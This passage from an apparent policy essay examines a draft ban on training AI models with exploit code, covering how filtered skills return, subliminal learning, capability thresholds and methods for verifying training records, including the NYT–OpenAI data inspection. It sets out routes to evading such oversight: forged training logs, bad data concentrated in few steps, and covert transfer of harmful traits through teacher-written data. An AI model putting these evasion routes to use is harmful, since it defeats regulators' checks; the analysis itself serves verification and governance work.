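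The evidence does make the ban's first claim doubtful. If general coding skill is the main source of the ability the ban targets, the ban removes examples of that ability but leaves most of what models need to learn it. The draft also permits textbook explanations and security patches. A legislature could also restrict ordinary code, as the 5 per cent cap does for a different purpose, but that would make models worse at finding and repairing flaws too. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* acknowledges that some dual-use abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

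### How a removed skill can return

Fine-tuning is the obvious way to restore knowledge that a filter removed. A few hundred steps are usually enough to undo safeguards added after training. *Deep Ignorance* reports that its filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid one of the alternative safeguards.

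But 305 million tokens is only 0.06 per cent of what those models read in pre-training. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such fine-tuning run takes close to 10 hours on a single high-end chip and costs about $50. In their own experiments, the most expensive recovery took 12 to 20 chip-hours and cost $47 to $79. The cost rose with model size, but even the largest model needed less than half a per cent of the computing used in pre-training.

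The data may cost more than the chips. *Deep Ignorance* notes that the collection of biological texts and test questions it used cost more than $200,000 to make, and that truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. The difficulty of collecting data offers less protection in cybersecurity. Suryanto and colleagues collected security text from the public web and mixed it with some general text, which gave them about 11.7 billion tokens for training, nearly 40 times as many as the attack in *Deep Ignorance* used. Working exploits are a small part of such text, but people publish them openly.

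Very small amounts of fine-tuning restore less of what filtering removed. Roland and colleagues gave their filtered models about half a million tokens on a removed subject, and the models remained clearly behind. The draft ban allows 100,000 tokens of exploit code after pre-training, a fifth of that amount. This gives the limit some support, though half a million tokens of research papers may teach less than the same amount of working code.

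A ban on training data also doesn't affect what a model reads after training, and a model may not need the knowledge in its weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, a filtered model that was given the abstract of a relevant paper answered questions about it well. An AI agent that can search the web can find such a text by itself. For known software flaws, the most useful text is often the patch, which *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) describes as a roadmap to the bug.

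The strangest route is subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described in a 2025 paper of that name. They gave a language model, the teacher, a trait such as a fondness for owls. The teacher then wrote sequences of numbers, and the researchers removed anything that didn't fit the format. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of these examples. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before fine-tuning. In another version, the teacher gave harmful advice, and the researchers also removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. Some of the harmful behaviour still passed to the student through the remaining numbers.

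The effect depends on shared starting weights. Numbers from one model had little influence on a student from an unrelated family, and showing the examples in a prompt, without training on them, didn't work. The mathematics explains why. Suppose teacher and student both start from the weights $W_0$, and the teacher's special training moves its weights by a small amount $\Delta_T$. The student then takes one small step towards imitating the teacher's outputs on some inputs $x$. If the loss is the squared difference between their outputs, the student's step is approximately

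$$\Delta_S = \eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[J(x)^\top J(x)\big]\,\Delta_T \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert J(x)\,\Delta_T\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

$J(x)$ describes how the outputs change with the weights, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the inputs, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The product on the right can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's direction, whatever the inputs are about. If the student starts from different weights, its $J(x)$ is different and the argument no longer applies.

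A developer could try to use this to get around the ban by training a teacher on exploit code, having it write harmless text, and training a clean copy of the base model, the student, on that text. A search of the student's data would find no exploits. The draft ban counts the earlier training of any model that a developer builds on, but it would miss the teacher's training because the student is built on the clean copy. Lawmakers could close this gap by also counting the training of every model that generated training data. It is unclear how much they should worry. Cloud and colleagues transmitted preferences and general tendencies, and in one small experiment the ability to recognise handwritten digits. Passing on something as complicated as exploit writing may be far harder.

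### Delay as a reason for an imperfect rule

Supporters of data rules can accept most of these findings and still defend the ban, because a rule can be useful without making harm impossible. If it forces attackers to collect data, rent chips and learn to fine-tune a model, some will give up, and others will make mistakes or lose time. Delays give defenders more time to install patches. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to become widely available within 6 to 12 months.

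This reply is convincing for biology, where the right data is scarce and filtering has clear effects. For exploit code, its strength depends on how long the delay would be, and recent progress suggests the delay may be short. Mythos Preview, from April 2026, had about ten times as many successes on ExploitGym as Claude Opus 4.6, from February. If progress continued at that pace, a ban that cut a model's success rate to a tenth would delay a given level of success by roughly two months. Scher argues that in AI development generally, progress in computing or algorithms can cancel out a restriction on data alone.

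How well filtering works also depends on who holds the weights. Anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public, so filtering does little to keep out a skill that someone with the data can restore for under $100. If the developer keeps the weights on its own computers, outsiders can't fine-tune them freely, and filtering should last longer. But that developer also has alternatives to the ban that keep the skill available to defenders, such as refusing dangerous requests, monitoring users and limiting access.

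### Capability thresholds and combined rules

Lawmakers could instead regulate the skill itself. A capability threshold either sets a maximum score on an agreed test or attaches duties to any model that scores above a set level. It applies equally whether the skill came from ordinary code, subliminal learning or an overlooked archive of exploits. Anthropic voluntarily made a decision of this kind when it restricted access to Mythos Preview. According to the system card, a report on the model's tests, Anthropic did so in response to the improvement in cyber abilities, and gave priority to partners that would use the model to secure their own systems.

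Rules based on test scores have problems too. Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic used from Cybench, a public set of hacking exercises, in every attempt, so a threshold on that test could not distinguish it from a model twice as capable. Scores can also understate a model's ability. Outside testers found that the model's performance was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could produce, so they described their results as a lower bound. And a threshold can be applied only once there is a model to test, when someone could already have stolen the weights.

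Shavit's combined rule applies such a test only above a certain amount of training. If $R$ is the number of operations used in reinforcement learning for writing code, $S_Z$ the score on benchmark $Z$, and $X$ and $Y$ the agreed limits, the rule is

$$R > X \;\Rightarrow\; S_Z \le Y$$

Suppose $X$ is $10^{24}$ operations and $Y$ is 20 per cent. A developer that uses $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations and scores 12 per cent complies, because its model didn't become dangerous by this measure. If another month of training raises the score to 35 per cent, the developer breaks the rule. A second developer whose model reaches 35 per cent with only $5 \times 10^{23}$ operations complies, although its model is just as capable.

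That last result is a weakness if the aim is to prevent break-ins, because a developer could stay below $X$ and obtain the skill from pre-training or from another model's outputs. Making the score alone decisive would close this loophole, and $X$ could then determine who must be tested and when. Any developer approaching $X$ would have to submit checkpoints during the run so that a verifier could notice a sharp rise before training ended. Smaller developers would avoid the cost of testing, but the rule could miss an unusually efficient one.

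A data rule could still be part of such a scheme. A ban on training tasks that reward breaking in would stop a developer from building the skill deliberately, while the test would detect skill that emerged by accident. Someone would still have to choose $X$ and $Y$. Shavit argues that they should depend on the resulting abilities, but adds that current methods can't reliably predict those abilities from the amount of training. Regulators would therefore have to revise both numbers as new models appeared. The verifier would also read $R$ from the training record, so a developer who forged the record could evade the combined rule as easily as the ban alone.

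## Testing whether a training record is authentic

A forged record would defeat the other checks, because every test of data or code described so far examines files that the developer supplies. If the developer has removed its exploit files from the declared copy, experts could read all of that copy without finding a violation. The verifier therefore has to find out whether training on the declared data, in the declared order and with the declared settings, produced the model's weights.

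The simplest test would be to repeat the training run and compare the results. Shavit gives four reasons why this is unworkable. The developer may refuse to reveal its data and weights. Repeating the run takes as much computing as the original. Small variations in the hardware make even honest repetitions produce different results. A match also wouldn't be conclusive, because a developer might find a false record that leads to the same weights.

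The computing required is enough to rule out repeating whole training runs as a routine check. Pre-training the larger Olmo 3 model took about 41,000 chip-days, and leading models take far more. Choi and colleagues point out that a government repeating every run would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. A practical test can repeat only a small part of a run, and must check the rest for signs of forgery using methods that need less computing.

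### From proof of learning to proof of training data

The method grew out of disputes over model ownership. If someone copies a company's model and claims to have trained it, the company needs evidence that it trained the model itself. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed that the trainer keep a log of the model's checkpoints, the data used between checkpoints, signatures of that data, and the training settings. A thief who has only the final weights would have to fabricate this record.

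To test the log, the verifier picks some neighbouring checkpoints and repeats the training between them. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) writes the condition that each logged step must satisfy as

$$d\big(W_{t+1},\, g(W_t, x_t)\big) \le \epsilon$$

where $g$ is the update rule, $x_t$ the data for that step, $d$ a measure of the distance between two sets of weights, and $\epsilon$ the tolerance for hardware variations. Jia and colleagues wanted a proof that costs less to verify than to produce and adds little to the cost of training.

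The original checks were designed to resist a cheat who uses less computing than the original run took, which is a reasonable assumption about a thief. A developer hiding exploit code is a more capable opponent, because it has the true record to work from and might pay for a second run to conceal the first. Other researchers also showed that false logs could pass these checks.

Choi and colleagues therefore set a stricter standard, which they call proof of training data. It combines a procedure that the developer follows when training and reporting with a procedure that the verifier follows when checking. Let $D^*$ be the data the developer really used to produce the final weights. The two procedures have to meet these conditions:

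- If the developer truthfully reports $D^*$, the verifier accepts with a probability of at least $1-\delta_1$.
- If the developer reports any other dataset, by any method that is computationally feasible, the verifier rejects it with a probability of at least $1-\delta_2$.

The chance of a false alarm is at most $\delta_1$ and the chance of a false pass at most $\delta_2$, and both must be far below one half.

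This standard requires both uniqueness and faithfulness. Uniqueness means that the developer can't find a second dataset that would produce the same final weights in a properly conducted run. Without it, a developer could report a clean dataset that produces the same weights instead of the one it used. Faithfulness means that the verifier can detect checkpoints that could not have come from training on the declared data.

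Choi and colleagues proposed tests for both but did not prove that the tests meet the definition. They also accepted that any practical procedure would almost certainly miss a false report that differs from the truth in only a few data points.

### The tests of 2023

Re-execution is the most direct of these tests. The verifier loads the checkpoint $W_{i-1}$, trains on the data declared for the next segment, and arrives at weights $\hat W_i$. It then compares them with the recorded checkpoint $W_i$:

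$$e_i = \frac{\lVert \hat W_i - W_i \rVert}{\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\lVert \hat W_i - W_{i-1} \rVert + \lVert W_i - W_{i-1} \rVert\big)}$$

The error is the distance between the two results divided by the average distance that the weights moved during the segment. If both versions moved 10 units and ended 0.2 apart, the error is 0.02. If they moved only 0.4 units and ended 0.2 apart, the error is 0.5, and the recorded data probably doesn't explain the recorded change. The verifier can set the limit on this error by repeating a segment several times and measuring how much honest results vary.

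Re-executing a segment costs as much as training it did, so the verifier can afford this for only a few. For the others, Choi and colleagues used an effect that, to their knowledge, nobody had documented before: a model does unusually well on text it has just read. They measured it with a memorisation score,

$$M(d, W) = \operatorname{mean}_{d' \in D_v} L(d', W) - L(d, W)$$

where $L$ is the loss, $d$ a passage from the declared data, and $D_v$ a set of similar passages that the developer kept out of training. Suppose the average loss on the held-out passages is 3.20. A passage the model hasn't read yet also has a loss of about 3.20, so it scores 0. Just after the model trains on it, its loss might be 3.05 and its score 0.15.

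The score peaks at this point because each update changes the weights to lower the loss on the current batch. Part of the improvement is general and helps just as much on held-out text, so the subtraction removes it. The rest is specific to the passages in the batch, and later updates on other passages gradually undo it. A genuine record therefore shows a jump in the score at the first checkpoint after the passage's declared place in the data, while invented checkpoints show no jump because they were never trained on that text.

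The same jump helps show whether the developer left out data it claims to have used. The verifier measures how much each held-out passage's score changed over a segment and marks the range containing the lowest tenth of those changes. Passages that the model trained on should rarely fall in that range. If 2 per cent of the declared passages do, compared with 10 per cent of the held-out ones, the developer skipped at most about a fifth of the segment. If it had skipped half, at least 5 per cent of the declared passages would fall in that range. The test gives only an upper limit on the share skipped, so a high result is a reason to re-execute the segment but does not prove that the developer's claim is false.

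Uniqueness needed a different method. Choi and colleagues required the developer to calculate the random seed from the dataset itself:

$$h_j = H(d_j), \qquad s = H\big(h_1 \,\Vert\, \ldots \,\Vert\, h_n \,\Vert\, \rho\big)$$

Here $H$ is a hash function, $h_j$ is the digest of item $d_j$ in a dataset of $n$ items, and $\Vert$ joins strings end to end. The developer chooses the short random number $\rho$, so it can still run several experiments on the same data. The seed $s$ determines the starting weights, the order of the data, and which passages to hold out.

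If a developer later deletes one exploit file from the corpus, the seed changes completely, and so do the starting weights and the expected order of the remaining files. The real checkpoints still carry traces of the old order. With 18 segments, a false order would put only about one passage in 18 in the segment where the model was trained on it, and the memorisation scores would reveal the mismatch. A verifier can recalculate the seed from the files' digests without seeing the text. But this check can't detect files that the developer trained on and left out of the calculation.

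### What the tests caught in 2023

Choi and colleagues ran the tests on the version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights. They trained it for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also examined public checkpoints of three Pythia models, with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights, because the research group EleutherAI had published the exact order of the models' training data. The memorisation effect appeared in both families and grew stronger in larger models, but seemed to weaken near the end of training, when the learning rate is low.

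They then simulated several kinds of false record:

| Kind of false record | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| A different dataset or order reported after training | The seed and the memorisation scores |
| Two separate runs presented as one | A sudden large change in the weights, and no memory of the earlier data after it |
| Invented checkpoints | No jump in the memorisation scores |
| Declared data that the developer never used | The count of passages with unusually low scores, then re-execution |
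| Undeclared data | Re-execution |

Most of these tests worked with only 1 per cent of the training data. The memorisation and seed checks took about 1.3 per cent as much computation as the original training, not counting re-execution.

Undeclared data matters most for a ban on exploit code. The memorisation scores can't detect it because the verifier doesn't have the missing text to test. Choi and colleagues added either 50 per cent more web text or 5 per cent more text from GitHub to one segment. An unusually large change in the weights indicated which segment to repeat, and re-execution clearly showed the difference in both cases.

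That smaller addition still came to roughly 25 million tokens of code. The draft ban's limit of one token per million would have allowed about 8,800 tokens in the whole run, almost 2,800 times fewer. The 2023 tests did not cover additions that small. Choi and colleagues wrote that their method could not yet detect copyright violations, which may involve a single book, or backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. They also excluded reinforcement learning, because the model produces much of the data during the run, so the developer can't hash it beforehand.

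Small additions were hard to catch for two reasons. The verifier might not re-execute the right segment, and even if it did, the effect of a few files might be too small to distinguish from hardware variations. Later work addressed both problems.

### Why honest repetitions differ

Hardware nondeterminism comes mostly from rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and the next addition gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

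An AI chip divides long sums among thousands of small processors, and different chips divide them differently. The same chip may also finish the parts in a different order each time. The resulting differences begin in the last digits but grow, because each training step starts from the results of the one before. A verifier that allows for these differences has to accept a range of results, which might include those in a false record.

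Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, found a way to repeat a training run exactly on a different type of chip. The developer calculates with 64-bit numbers and rounds each intermediate result to 32 bits. This removes most of the differences between the chips' results, since they affect only the digits that rounding discards. Occasionally, two chips get results on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, so one rounds up and the other down. The developer therefore records which way it rounded results close to a boundary, and the verifier copies those choices.

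The researchers tested this on an image model with 23 million weights and a version of GPT-2 with 117 million weights. The final weights were identical on three types of Nvidia chip. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and the verifier's repetition took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. For GPT-2, the rounding log needed about 20 megabytes per step, compared with 2.78 gigabytes for storing the weights at each step. The verifier needed only 20 to 25 of the recorded rounding choices in an average step. The developer has some freedom in how to round, but can't use it to add data, because the verifier repeats the declared training.

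Exact repetition also makes disputes easier to settle. The developer and the verifier each store a digest of every checkpoint. If their final digests differ, they compare the ones halfway through, then halfway through the part that contains the first difference, and so on. With 1,024 checkpoints, ten comparisons are enough to find where the two runs first differ. A judge can then repeat only the training between the last matching checkpoint and the next one.

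In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) at the company Gensyn trained a language model with 1.61 billion weights. They avoided the rounding log by making different machines calculate identically. Their software adds numbers in one fixed order on all hardware and treats extremely small numbers the same way everywhere. It calculates each random number directly from the seed and a position, so the result doesn't depend on how many processors share the work. The order of the data doesn't depend on the size of the cluster either. As a result, anyone can repeat a single step of the run on one ordinary computer, including an Apple laptop, and should get exactly the published result.

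Fixing the order of additions slows a chip down, because it can't use the fastest order, but how much depends on the method. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites a case in which it reduced the speed of matrix multiplication, the main operation in a neural network, by about 20 per cent. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports only "minimal performance overhead" from the training software that the Chinese company DeepSeek built for these models, which gives identical results each time. DeepSeek did this mainly to find bugs and investigate sudden jumps in the loss. That is encouraging for verification, because developers are more likely to adopt a practice that also helps them train better models. But software that repeats a run exactly on the developer's own cluster may not give the same result on a verifier's different chips.

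Exact repetition removes the need for a tolerance, but an honest record can still fail to match. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues) describes how software bugs and hardware glitches can corrupt a large run without being noticed until much later. If a faulty chip miscalculated one step, a correct repetition of that step would give a different result from the one recorded.

### Comparing gradients instead of weights

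Where exact repetition is impractical, the verifier can still choose a narrower tolerance. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for customers who pay another company to fine-tune a model. The customer publishes the starting model, data and settings in advance. The company saves checkpoints at regular intervals during training and commits to them on a blockchain, a shared ledger that nobody can secretly alter. After the company has committed to the checkpoints, the system randomly chooses which intervals a committee will repeat.

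The committee compares gradients instead of weights. It uses the same batch to calculate the gradient at its own result and at the company's claimed result, then finds the difference for each weight. A single overall distance could hide a large deviation in a few weights, so OVIG sorts the differences by size and sets a separate limit at each of many percentiles, such as the 50th and the 95th.

Su and colleagues set the limits by running the same honest training on ten types of chip, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD, and recording the largest differences. They used models for language, images and image generation. In the main tests, at most 0.43 per cent of honest steps exceeded these limits. They tripled the limits for actual use. When they reused limits from one dataset on another, the worst false-alarm rate was 1.1 per cent.

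OVIG detected every violation tested in the intervals that the committee repeated. These violations included leaving out a tenth of a batch, using an outdated gradient, calculating with lower precision than declared, and altering the input, by just one token for the language models. With intervals of one step, the differences were typically between several hundred and two million times the limit. These changes were much smaller than the additions that Choi and colleagues tested, but OVIG was checking the fine-tuning of a small part of each model, not a full pre-training run.

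Su and colleagues also simulated a company that knows OVIG's limits and tries to make the model give chosen wrong answers without exceeding them. With no check, the company succeeded for 86 per cent of its targets on the language model Qwen3-4B. OVIG's limits reduced this to zero. Comparing weights worked for single steps but failed completely for intervals of 2,000 steps. A memorisation test in the style of Choi and colleagues' 2023 work made no difference, though this result is a little unfair to them because they meant the test to be used together with re-execution.

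When a committee of five repeated 5 per cent of the training intervals, each 2,000 steps long, the extra computing was 14.3 per cent of the computing used for training. The long intervals reduced the stored evidence from about 90 terabytes to less than 50 gigabytes.

OVIG works only if most committee members are honest, someone sets the limits honestly, and the company cares about losing its upfront deposit. It also offers no confidentiality. A customer who orders fine-tuning already knows what the data should be, but a regulator has to rely on the developer to declare it. To use OVIG, a regulator would therefore have to make the developer commit to its data and settings before training.

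### How Training Witnesses works

Both OVIG and the tests of 2023 rely on checkpoints that may be thousands of steps apart. Training Witnesses, the system by Liu and Sharma that adds a signed entry to a chain at every weight update, checks individual steps as they happen. Its recording program runs on the developer's own computers alongside the training software. For each step, it does the following:

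1. It records fingerprints of the weights, the optimizer's state and the batch before the update.
2. The training software performs the update, and the program records fingerprints of the new weights and optimizer's state.
3. The program calculates a random number from a hash of these entries. In 1 per cent of cases, this number selects the step for replay.
4. For a selected step, the program restores the earlier state, applies the declared update and compares the results.
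5. It signs the entry and moves on to a new signing key, so nobody can reuse the old one.

The program chooses whether to check a step only after the step's result is on record, so the developer can't limit its cheating to steps that escape the check. The program then immediately repeats any step it chooses on the same hardware, so differences between chip types don't matter and the developer needn't store a full checkpoint for every step.

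Hashing billions of weights at every step would be slow, so the program first makes a much smaller sketch of them. It multiplies each matrix of weights by a fixed narrow matrix $Q$:

$$r = WQ$$

and hashes the result. If each row of $W$ has 1,000 weights and $Q$ has 10 columns, the sketch keeps only 10 numbers per row. Some changes to the weights leave all 10 the same, but Liu and Sharma proved that any such change must alter at least 11 weights in the row. Someone who replaces the weights between steps therefore can't avoid detection by changing just a few of them. In an experiment on a model with 100 million weights, the researchers deliberately tried to alter its behaviour without changing the sketch. The sketch still exposed every altered version they tested.

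The data fingerprints can also be used to search for particular text. The program computes a short hash for every run of tokens of a set length. With a length of 50, a file of 2,000 tokens produces 1,951 hashes, and changing one token affects at most 50 of them. A regulator with a list of known exploits could hash them in the same way and look for matches in the chain without seeing the rest of the data. This would work better for a law that bans listed files than for the draft, which also covers unlisted exploits.

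An outside verifier then checks the signatures, confirms that each step begins where the last one ended, and makes a sketch of the released model to see whether it appears in the chain. This needs one processor core and none of the chips used for training. The developer now does the most demanding part of the work, which makes training take up to 19% longer.

The guarantee depends on these assumptions:

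- The developer can't forge, copy or modify the recording program, even though the program runs on the developer's computers.
- The hash functions and signatures are secure.
- The developer gets one attempt at each registered run, and abandoning it counts as a failure.
- The verifier can examine the starting weights and optimizer's state, and the developer has hidden nothing important in them.

Of these assumptions, the one about the recording program is the hardest to accept. Liu and Sharma protect the program by obscuring how it works. That may stop a student who wants a higher place on a leaderboard, but a government with skilled hackers would have complete control of the machine and months to study the program. Liu and Sharma did not do a full professional security audit. In a small test, they asked an AI agent, Kimi K3, to produce a false record, and it had not succeeded after eight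 hours. Their design also allows a slower version that would use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the program ran correctly.

The one-attempt rule is awkward for large runs, which crash and restart, as Olmo 3's did. The system also doesn't cover a model's earlier training. A developer that starts from someone else's weights would need a separate chain for how those weights were produced, which the draft ban requires it to account for.

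### What replaying 1 per cent of the steps can catch

Suppose a developer uses undeclared data in $k$ steps, and the verifier replays each step with a probability of 1 per cent. If a replay always reveals the problem, the chance of catching at least one bad step is

$$1 - 0.99^k$$

| Bad steps | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63.4% |
| 300 | 95.1% |

The total length of the run doesn't matter. Three hundred bad steps are as likely to be caught among 1.4 million as among 14,000.

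Liu and Sharma's measured detection rates closely matched their predictions, and the system caught almost every attempt that added enough data to plant a backdoor. In these experiments, the added data was spread evenly over the run. The mathematically guaranteed chance of detecting a single bad step is lower than 1 per cent, because it allows for a worst case in which a replay fails to detect a change in the weights.

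When a few files are enough to break a rule, the chance of catching them depends more on how they are spread across training steps than on how many there are. Suppose the pre-training of the smaller Olmo 3 model included nearly 3,000 undeclared exploit files of 2,000 tokens each, about as much as the draft ban allows. If they were scattered through the web text, they would affect nearly 3,000 steps, and the verifier would almost certainly replay at least one. But the same files would fill less than one and a half batches, so they could be confined to two steps, and the chance of catching them would then be about 2 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching a single bad step, the verifier would have to replay 95 per cent of the run.

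A verifier can improve these odds by checking some stages more closely than others. If fine-tuning takes 1 per cent of the computing, replaying all of it takes as much computing as replaying a random 1 per cent of the whole run. Replaying a whole stage would suit the draft's limit of 100,000 tokens after pre-training, which would fit easily into one of Olmo 3's pre-training batches.

Many verifiers could also share the work. Donaghy and colleagues propose that independent volunteers each certify some steps of OPEN-1B until they have covered the whole run. If 300 people each replayed a random 1 per cent of the steps, they would have a 95 per cent chance of catching even a single bad step, using three times the compute of the original training. If 100 people divided the steps among themselves, they could cover the whole run with only as much compute as the original training. This works for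 OPEN-1B because its data and checkpoints are public, but a leading developer is very unlikely to agree to publish its own.

A low chance of detection may still deter a developer if the penalty is high enough. In OVIG's example of a fine-tuning job, the deposit needed to make cheating unprofitable is about $256 if the verifier repeats 10 per cent of the intervals, and about $2,436 if it repeats 1 per cent. The same reasoning could apply to fines, though it assumes that the verifier can estimate what the developer would gain by cheating.

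Keeping some tests secret could also help. Shavit notes that a developer has to commit to its record without knowing how the verifier will examine it. The verifier can therefore withhold some of its tests, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity.

### Reinforcement learning

Choi and colleagues left a gap for reinforcement learning, where a developer can't hash the training text in advance because the model hasn't written it yet. Recent work on exact repetition has also narrowed this gap. The developer can commit to the starting checkpoint, the tasks, the scoring program and the seed. If the software always generates the same text from the same inputs, these commitments determine what the model will write, and a verifier can regenerate it.

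Until recently, calculations did not match exactly even within a single training run, because developers use one program to generate text quickly and another to train the model, and the two calculate slightly different probabilities. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) presents a method that makes the two agree exactly, even when they divide the model among different numbers of chips. *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (2026) describes a system called Unimatch with the same goal. Apart from checking records, developers want the programs to agree because a mismatch can make training unstable.

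Making a model's computations exactly repeatable can slow them down. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that an early method reduced the speed of text generation by about 61.5 per cent, and that the SGLang software team later cut the loss to about 34 per cent. The same team worked with another project to make reinforcement learning fully reproducible. The paper concludes that exact repetition of large models is a "tractable engineering problem".

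For the ban on exploit code, a verifier could then pick a random training task, have the recorded checkpoint attempt it again, and see whether it writes the text in the record. If the record shows harmless answers but the checkpoint produces a working exploit, the record is false. Tasks that involve the outside world are harder to repeat. An agent that searched the web in March would get different pages in June, so the developer would have to store every response it received, and the verifier would need a way to tell whether those responses are genuine.

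## Checking records that must stay confidential

To replay even one training step, a verifier needs the weights from before that step and the batch of data used in it. Developers have good reason not to share these. At two bytes per weight, a model with 405 billion weights takes up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on a drive smaller than a phone, and anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying to train it. A competitor could also learn from the data and training code how to build the next model.

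The verifier fears that a developer that keeps the files and runs the exploit search itself could rig the test by searching a cleaned copy, altering the search program or inventing the result. Whoever controls the computer that does the checking can deceive the other side, and the available methods differ mainly in who controls it.

### Supervised inspection in the New York Times case

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying its articles to train the models behind ChatGPT, and several other news publishers brought similar cases. To find out which articles OpenAI had used, they needed to search its training data. OpenAI agreed to let them look at the data on its equipment but not take it away.

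The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order re* (2024) sets out the inspection rules that OpenAI and the publishers negotiated. OpenAI provided the data in a secure room at its San Francisco offices or another place of its choice. The publishers' lawyers and experts had to give five days' notice, show photo identification and sign a log. They worked on a laptop that could connect to the machine holding the data but not to any unauthorised device. The room was normally open from 8:30 to 5:00 on business days, but they could arrange for automated searches to run overnight. They could not bring in phones, cameras or drives.

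The laptop came with tools for viewing and searching the data. If the inspectors wanted other software, they had to supply a licensed copy seven days ahead and get OpenAI's approval, which it could not unreasonably refuse. They could record statistics, such as the number of matches, but could not copy training text into their notes. To take an excerpt away, they had to save it in a special folder with its file name and line numbers, and OpenAI then had seven business days to release it or object. OpenAI could watch them from outside the room, but only to prevent copying. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order re* (2025), approved by the same judge, set nearly identical rules for Microsoft's data from the later stages of training OpenAI's models.

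These rules protect the developer against theft much better than they protect the inspectors against a rigged test. OpenAI had to provide the data as kept in the ordinary course of business, but it did not have to commit to a digest of the data. An inspector who finds an article in the room has strong evidence that OpenAI copied it, but one who doesn't find it can't tell whether OpenAI never had the article or left out the file that contained it.

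A verifier checking for exploit code also couldn't keep any of its tests secret, because the developer approves the software and so learns which classifier or list of exploits the verifier plans to use. The publishers had the full text of what they were looking for, but inspectors enforcing the draft ban would have to recognise exploits they had never seen, and then run them on a computer with the vulnerable product installed.

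### Disputes over searches and lost results

The inspection soon led to disputes. In a joint letter to the court dated 1 November 2024, the News Plaintiffs complained of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. They accused OpenAI of refusing to install some software and shutting down searches that were still running. Their lawyers and experts had already spent 27 person-days in the room and found millions of the plaintiffs' works, but didn't know how many more there were. The plaintiffs asked the court to order OpenAI to identify the works itself.

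OpenAI replied in the same letter that the publishers had caused the disruptions by overloading the file system with badly formed searches. It had set up several hundred terabytes of text for them and installed hundreds of tools. It wrote that some of the other software they requested was for processing maps or sound, or didn't exist. It also objected that the publishers' formal questions about nearly 20 million works amounted to almost 500 million separate requests.

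On 14 November, OpenAI's engineers erased the publishers' search results from one of the two virtual machines the publishers were using. OpenAI recovered most of the files but not the folder structure and file names. Without these, the publishers could not use the results to show where OpenAI had used their articles, and they had to repeat a week's work. *OpenAI accidentally deleted potential evidence in NY Times copyright lawsuit (updated)* reported that the publishers had no reason to think the deletion was intentional. OpenAI disputes this account in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. It says the Times had asked for a change to the machine's setup, which wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive that the Times should not have been using to store its searches. OpenAI maintains that no data was lost and that the Times only had to run the searches again.

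Nobody disputes that the results were on a machine that OpenAI managed. A verifier could avoid this problem by taking a digest of its results out of the room every evening and keeping a second copy on a sealed drive that neither side can open alone.

In July 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to punish OpenAI, mostly over records of ChatGPT conversations, but also accusing it of hiding its ability to search its training data. OpenAI had told the court in September 2024 that it did "not currently have tools to search [the training datasets] efficiently". The publishers allege that it had already searched for their articles by then, and that a company witness admitted this in April 2026. The public version of the motion blacks out most of the testimony, so outsiders can't judge how well it supports the accusation. The publishers count at least fourteen motions and eleven hearings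 over evidence that they believe OpenAI should have provided at the start. OpenAI opposed the motion on 14 August, saying that the publishers had mischaracterised events and were complaining about routine practices, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026).

The publishers now assert rights in 10.8 million works. On 2 November 2026, they were still waiting for a ruling on whether training on those works was fair use, a defence that permits some copying without a licence (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

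Courts can also order a developer to hand over data. In January 2025, a federal judge in California made OpenAI give a dataset used to train GPT-4 to lawyers for a group of authors, according to Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025). Experts with their own copy can use any software without the developer watching, but the developer has to trust them to keep the data safe.

### Trusted clusters

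Shavit proposes moving the check to a computer that neither side controls alone. A trusted cluster is a set of chips that both developer and verifier accept, with no connection to the outside world. In outline, a check on it would go as follows:

1. The developer gives the verifier digests of its training record, but not the record itself.
2. The developer loads the full record onto the cluster, which recalculates the digests and confirms that they match.
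3. The cluster tests whether the record is authentic, for example by repeating randomly chosen parts of the training.
4. The cluster runs the verifier's programs for the rule itself, such as a search for exploit code or a benchmark for the final weights.
5. The cluster releases whether the record passed or failed, and nothing else.

The digests have to come first, or the developer could make only the parts chosen for repetition genuine and invent the rest.

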